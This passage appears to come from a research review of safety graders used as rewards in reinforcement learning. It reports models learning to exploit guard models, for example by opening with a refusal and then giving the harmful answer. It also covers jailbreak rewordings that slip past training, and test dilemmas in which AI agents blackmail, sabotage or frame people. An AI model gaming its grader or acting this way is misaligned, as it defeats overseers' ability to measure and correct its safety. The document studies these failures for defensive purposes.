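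Good calibration didn't remove the blind spot either. Jev's expected calibration error on this test was 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, but it missed about as many harmful responses. A newer version of Jev still missed 29. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

### When training moves harm into the blind spot

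Lee and colleagues then used Jev to train two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. On other prompts, the reward penalised refusals, and in some runs it also included a helpfulness score. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the responses for measurement only.

In one Llama run, Qwen3Guard labelled 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful early in training, and the judge, Jev, confidently passed about 15 of them. Later, Qwen3Guard labelled 30 as harmful, and Jev confidently passed about 5. The number of harmful responses that Jev passed fell by almost two-thirds, but their share of all harmful responses rose from 14% to 18% because other harmful responses fell faster. The rise in share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was learning to exploit the judge.

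Qwen3Guard's labels show that the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. gpt-oss-120b's labels show a fall in ten of the 11.

The result was different when the team turned the same probability into a yes-or-no reward, which was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of the four comparable Llama runs per 1,000 responses to harmful prompts.

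| Reward | Harmful, early | Harmful, late | Harmful but passed, early | Harmful but passed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 103 | 30 | 14.8 | 5.4 |
| Probability, second run | 139 | 40 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Yes or no, first run | 171 | 165 | 24.1 | 39.3 |
| Yes or no, second run | 195 | 124 | 20.0 | 37.4 |

In the last row, total harm fell by more than a third while the harm that Jev passed nearly doubled. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this. On HarmBench, the success rate of attacks fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% in both yes-or-no runs.

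The yes-or-no reward gives a response with a 45% probability of harm the same score as one with 1%, so it doesn't train the model to move away from borderline answers. GRPO also learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, and the yes-or-no reward produces few of them. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses earned the same reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Converting harm scores to yes or no protected the supportive answer in the earlier example from small grader errors, but it may leave more harm in the blind spot. The team tested the yes-or-no reward only on Llama and didn't test rewards with three or five levels.

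Most of the growth seems to have come from medical and mental-health prompts, where passed harm rose by 5.2 percentage points in one yes-or-no run and 6.7 in the other. On the remaining prompts it rose by only 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. The finding is tentative because the team chose this split after seeing the results, and there was no significant change on health prompts according to gpt-oss-120b. If it is right, a separate penalty for health advice would not solve the problem as long as Jev calculated it, because Jev would pass the same answers.

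The blind spot may also be smaller than these labels suggest. Two people reviewed 200 responses from the end of two runs with the probability reward. Of 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". The reviewers often disagreed, and they never both called a confidently passed response harmful. Many of these cases are probably borderline.

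Ten of the confidently passed responses had a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o mini, the stronger judge in the training runs, flagged none of them, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one. With so few cases and such uncertain labels, it is hard to say whether the judges or the reviewers were wrong.

### Refusals that contain the harmful answer

The clearest case of grader exploitation occurred when WildGuard replaced Jev as the grader. By Qwen3Guard's ratings, harmful responses fell from 88 to 4 per 1,000 in one run and from 101 to 6 in the other. But by gpt-oss-120b's ratings, harmful responses that WildGuard rated safe became more common in both runs, and in one their rate doubled, from 9.5 to 20.1 per 1,000. Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of 310 such responses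 unsafe.

Guard models' training data may explain this. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A guard model can learn from such data that words of refusal make a response safe, whatever else the response contains.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models by adding a sentence of refusal to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. Many of the guards then changed their verdict to harmless. WildGuard was among the most affected, and small guards were usually more affected than larger ones from the same family. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations and redirections, were much less affected. Suppressing a small number of components inside seven of the guards removed about 79% of the failures on the main tests, and the guards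 still recognised genuine refusals.

They edited finished responses and did not train a language model against the guards. The WildGuard runs suggest that a model can learn to exploit the same weakness through reinforcement learning alone. Splitting the reward into categories would offer little protection if one guard calculated every term, because a few words of refusal could lower all its harm scores.

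### The same request in different words

A model can also learn to refuse a request in the wordings used in training but comply when someone rephrases it. Wang and colleagues, whose judge checks for ten harms separately, tried to prevent this by training on several versions of each request. Some versions, called anchors, were multiple-choice questions or used other formats that a program can check exactly. The rest were open-ended prompts, often written as jailbreaks, that only the judge could score.

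Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), adds a term to GRPO that depends on

gap = average reward on the anchors − average reward on the open-ended prompt.

Suppose the model scores 2.0 on the anchors and 1.2 on a jailbreak version of the same request. The gap is 0.8, and the extra term pushes the model more strongly towards high-scoring responses to the jailbreak. If the jailbreak version scores 2.4, the gap is −0.4 and the term pushes the model away from those responses, because a higher score on a prompt that only the judge can check may mean that the model is exploiting the judge. AIR treats the anchor average as fixed, whereas V-REx, a simpler penalty on any difference between versions, can also shrink the gap by making the model worse on the anchors.

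The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on safety prompts in familiar wordings and on new ones that other models had written using different procedures. A group of prompts that make the same request counts as correct only if the model handles every version correctly.

| Training | Familiar wordings, prompts correct | Familiar wordings, groups correct | New wordings, prompts correct | New wordings, groups correct |
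|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

Plain GRPO overfitted the wordings. Its accuracy fell by 24 points on new ones, compared with 10 points for AIR.

The percentages for new wordings fit a test with four prompts in each group. If the GRPO model's failures had been random, it would have handled all four prompts correctly in 0.73⁴, or 28%, of the groups. It did so in only 14%, so it probably failed on the same type of wording in many groups. With AIR, random failures would give 61%, almost exactly the observed figure.

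GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, was correct on 85.1% of the new prompts but only 26.5% of the groups. The gap may reflect unfamiliar answer formats more than safety.

In another test, the team replaced the judge with a program that gave full reward to any open-ended response containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO soon earned almost the maximum reward but had not become safer, according to a proper judge. The model trained with AIR earned the same high reward and also became safer, because a reliable check still applied to the anchors.

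This protection requires turning a harm into questions with clear answers. That is easy for a request to write malware but much harder for a message from someone in distress, where a good reply depends on tone and judgement. A model that picks the right option may still write a bad answer.

A judge that is asked about ten harms can still miss some of them. For each harm, it scores the log-odds that the response is safe. It counts the response as safe if most of the ten scores are clearly safe and none is below −0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability that the response is unsafe. A response that the judge rates 60% likely to help with wrongdoing therefore still earns the full reward for safety, as long as most of the other harms are clearly absent.

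Rewording harmful requests also makes much larger models give unsafe answers more often. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, introduced a test called DiagSafe and ran it on 11 open-weight models with 8 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. One part of the test consists of direct harmful requests and common jailbreaks. The other hides harmful requests inside ordinary-looking tasks with instructions about role, tone or format. Every model's rate of unsafe answers was higher on the second part, by a factor of 1.9 to 8.4, and eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers there more than 40% of the time. The second part used the same kinds of harm as the first, so a longer list of categories would not have helped.

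### What a category average can hide

DiagSafe also shows how much a developer's findings depend on the level of detail they examine. Its taxonomy has 11 broad categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 individual labels. Li and colleagues compared three models with similar overall results, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| What the rate covers | Gap between the safest and least safe model |
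|---|---|
| All prompts | 2.3 points |
| Crime and violence (broad) | 0.3 points |
| Animal welfare (narrow, within crime and violence) | 8.3 points |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats (broad) | 5.1 points |
| Radiological and nuclear threats (narrow) | 14.4 points |

On radiological and nuclear threats, the safest of the three models gave unsafe answers 11.6% of the time, and the least safe did so 26.0% of the time. A developer who uses one penalty for all such weapons could therefore see an acceptable average and miss a serious weakness on one kind of weapon.

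Some of these gaps could be chance. DiagSafe has 3,489 prompts, or about 100 for each of the 34 narrower categories. With so few prompts per category, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 5 points, so the result for animal welfare is weak evidence. The nuclear gap is harder to dismiss, although it is the largest of many gaps. The 84 labels have only about 42 prompts each, too few to compare models reliably.

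A more detailed category definition didn't improve the grader much either. The team compared verdicts from a judge called Hy3 with human labels on 236 responses. Hy3 agreed with people 87.3% of the time when it had a general safety instruction, and 86.9% when it had a detailed definition of the relevant category. With criteria written for the particular prompt, agreement rose to 95.3%. Two other judges also did best with prompt-specific criteria, while the category definition changed their agreement by about 2 points at most. Hy3 also wrote the criteria, which may have helped it, but that doesn't explain the other two judges' gains. A developer who wants accurate reward terms for each category may get more from criteria for each training prompt than from a finer taxonomy.

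### Graders that take the rules as input

Most guard models learn one list of harm categories and apply it everywhere. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader called the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM). It takes the rules as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the list without retraining the model.

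The team trained the grader on real conversations with altered rules. In some examples, another model invented a new category that either made a previously acceptable response unsafe or did not apply to it. In others, the grader scored the same response under a strict and a lenient version of one rule, and had to give it a lower score under the strict version. The team kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test showed that the strict version caught at least 95% of what the lenient one caught.

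They then tested the grader on two sets of rules that were not used in its training. They measured its performance by F1 score, which is high only if a grader catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Grader | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.869 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no safety training as a grader | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| CSRM without the invented categories | 0.815 | 0.692 |
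| CSRM | 0.946 | 0.758 |

Llama Guard 3 does well on CoSApien but almost completely fails on DynaBench, whose rules often have little to do with common ideas of harm. An ordinary language model that reads the rules does far better on DynaBench. CSRM improves on both, and most of its gain on CoSApien comes from the invented categories.

Even CSRM does not depend only on the rules it receives. With the full list, it flagged 84.3% of the responses that violated a particular category. When Jiang and colleagues deleted that category from the list, it still flagged about 72% of them. The rate fell to about 14% only when they replaced the category with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. This may help when the list has a gap, but deleting an outdated rule would have little effect on the reward, so the developer would have to add a rule that explicitly allows the content.

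The team also used CSRM as a reward, multiplied by a helpfulness score as in OpenAI's safe-completion training. They trained Mistral-7B to follow safety policies for five settings, including film production and language learning. These are the averages for reinforcement learning:

| Grader in the reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
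| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

Models trained with CSRM as the grader had the best combined score in all five settings because they were more helpful, but in each setting they were less safe than the model trained with plain Llama as the grader. The team did not specifically study whether models learned to exploit CSRM. A grader that follows written rules closely could reward answers that follow a rule's wording but still do harm.

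### The case for teaching principles

No list can name every harm, so some developers try to teach a model the reasons behind the rules. The most direct evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

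| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the person faces the dilemma in these examples and the AI only gives advice.

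Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. Developers who train on cases like the test therefore gain little safety and can no longer use the test to measure it.

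The quality of the reasons mattered as well as the topic. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

Varied prompts helped in reinforcement learning too. The team took ordinary chat prompts with harmful requests, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of software tools the model did not need. Training on a mix that included these prompts improved behaviour in the dilemmas faster than training on the plain versions alone.

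Most of these experiments used supervised training, though the team reports similar effects from using the same prompts with rewards. They also concern what an agent does rather than whether a model gives harmful answers about drugs or self-harm. Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments on harassment are closer to harm categories, and also used examples that contained reasons.

Written principles can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a specification of the models' values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their documents discussed different specifications.

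*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns against narrow rules, such as one that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person. Askell and colleagues worry that the model would learn a broader lesson from such a rule, that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Mu and colleagues' method includes a very similar rule for supportive refusals. The warning is an argument, not an experimental result, but a model could learn the same lesson from a penalty in the self-harm category if the grader checked for little besides a referral.

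OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version keeps firm boundaries but drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

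### The case for explicit rules

Rules are easier to check than principles because, as Mu and colleagues observed, graders judge narrow points more accurately than a whole policy. A vague standard also leaves more room for a model to exploit the grader. Teaching principles may therefore reduce overfitting to the list of categories, but it may make overfitting to the grader more likely if the reward is also based on those principles. Kutasov and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by putting the principles into training examples.

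Rules are also easier to revise one at a time, whereas a change to a general principle could affect any answer.

Askell and colleagues grant that rules are more transparent and predictable, and harder to argue a model out of. They also keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, including sexual material involving children and serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. A mistake in these areas could do so much damage that a rule is worth having even if it is occasionally too strict. The argument is weaker for self-harm, where a rigid answer can itself do damage.

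Targeted training can also work well on the failures it targets. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to correct ten kinds of failure, one at a time, and for all ten it found changes that improved the target benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities. But the results on the dilemmas in the earlier study showed that a score on the target can improve while behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Claude had three benchmarks for privacy violations, so a developer could train against two and keep the third as a check.

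Teaching principles has not solved the problem of generalisation either. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who teach principles therefore still need to test for individual harms, including some left out of training.
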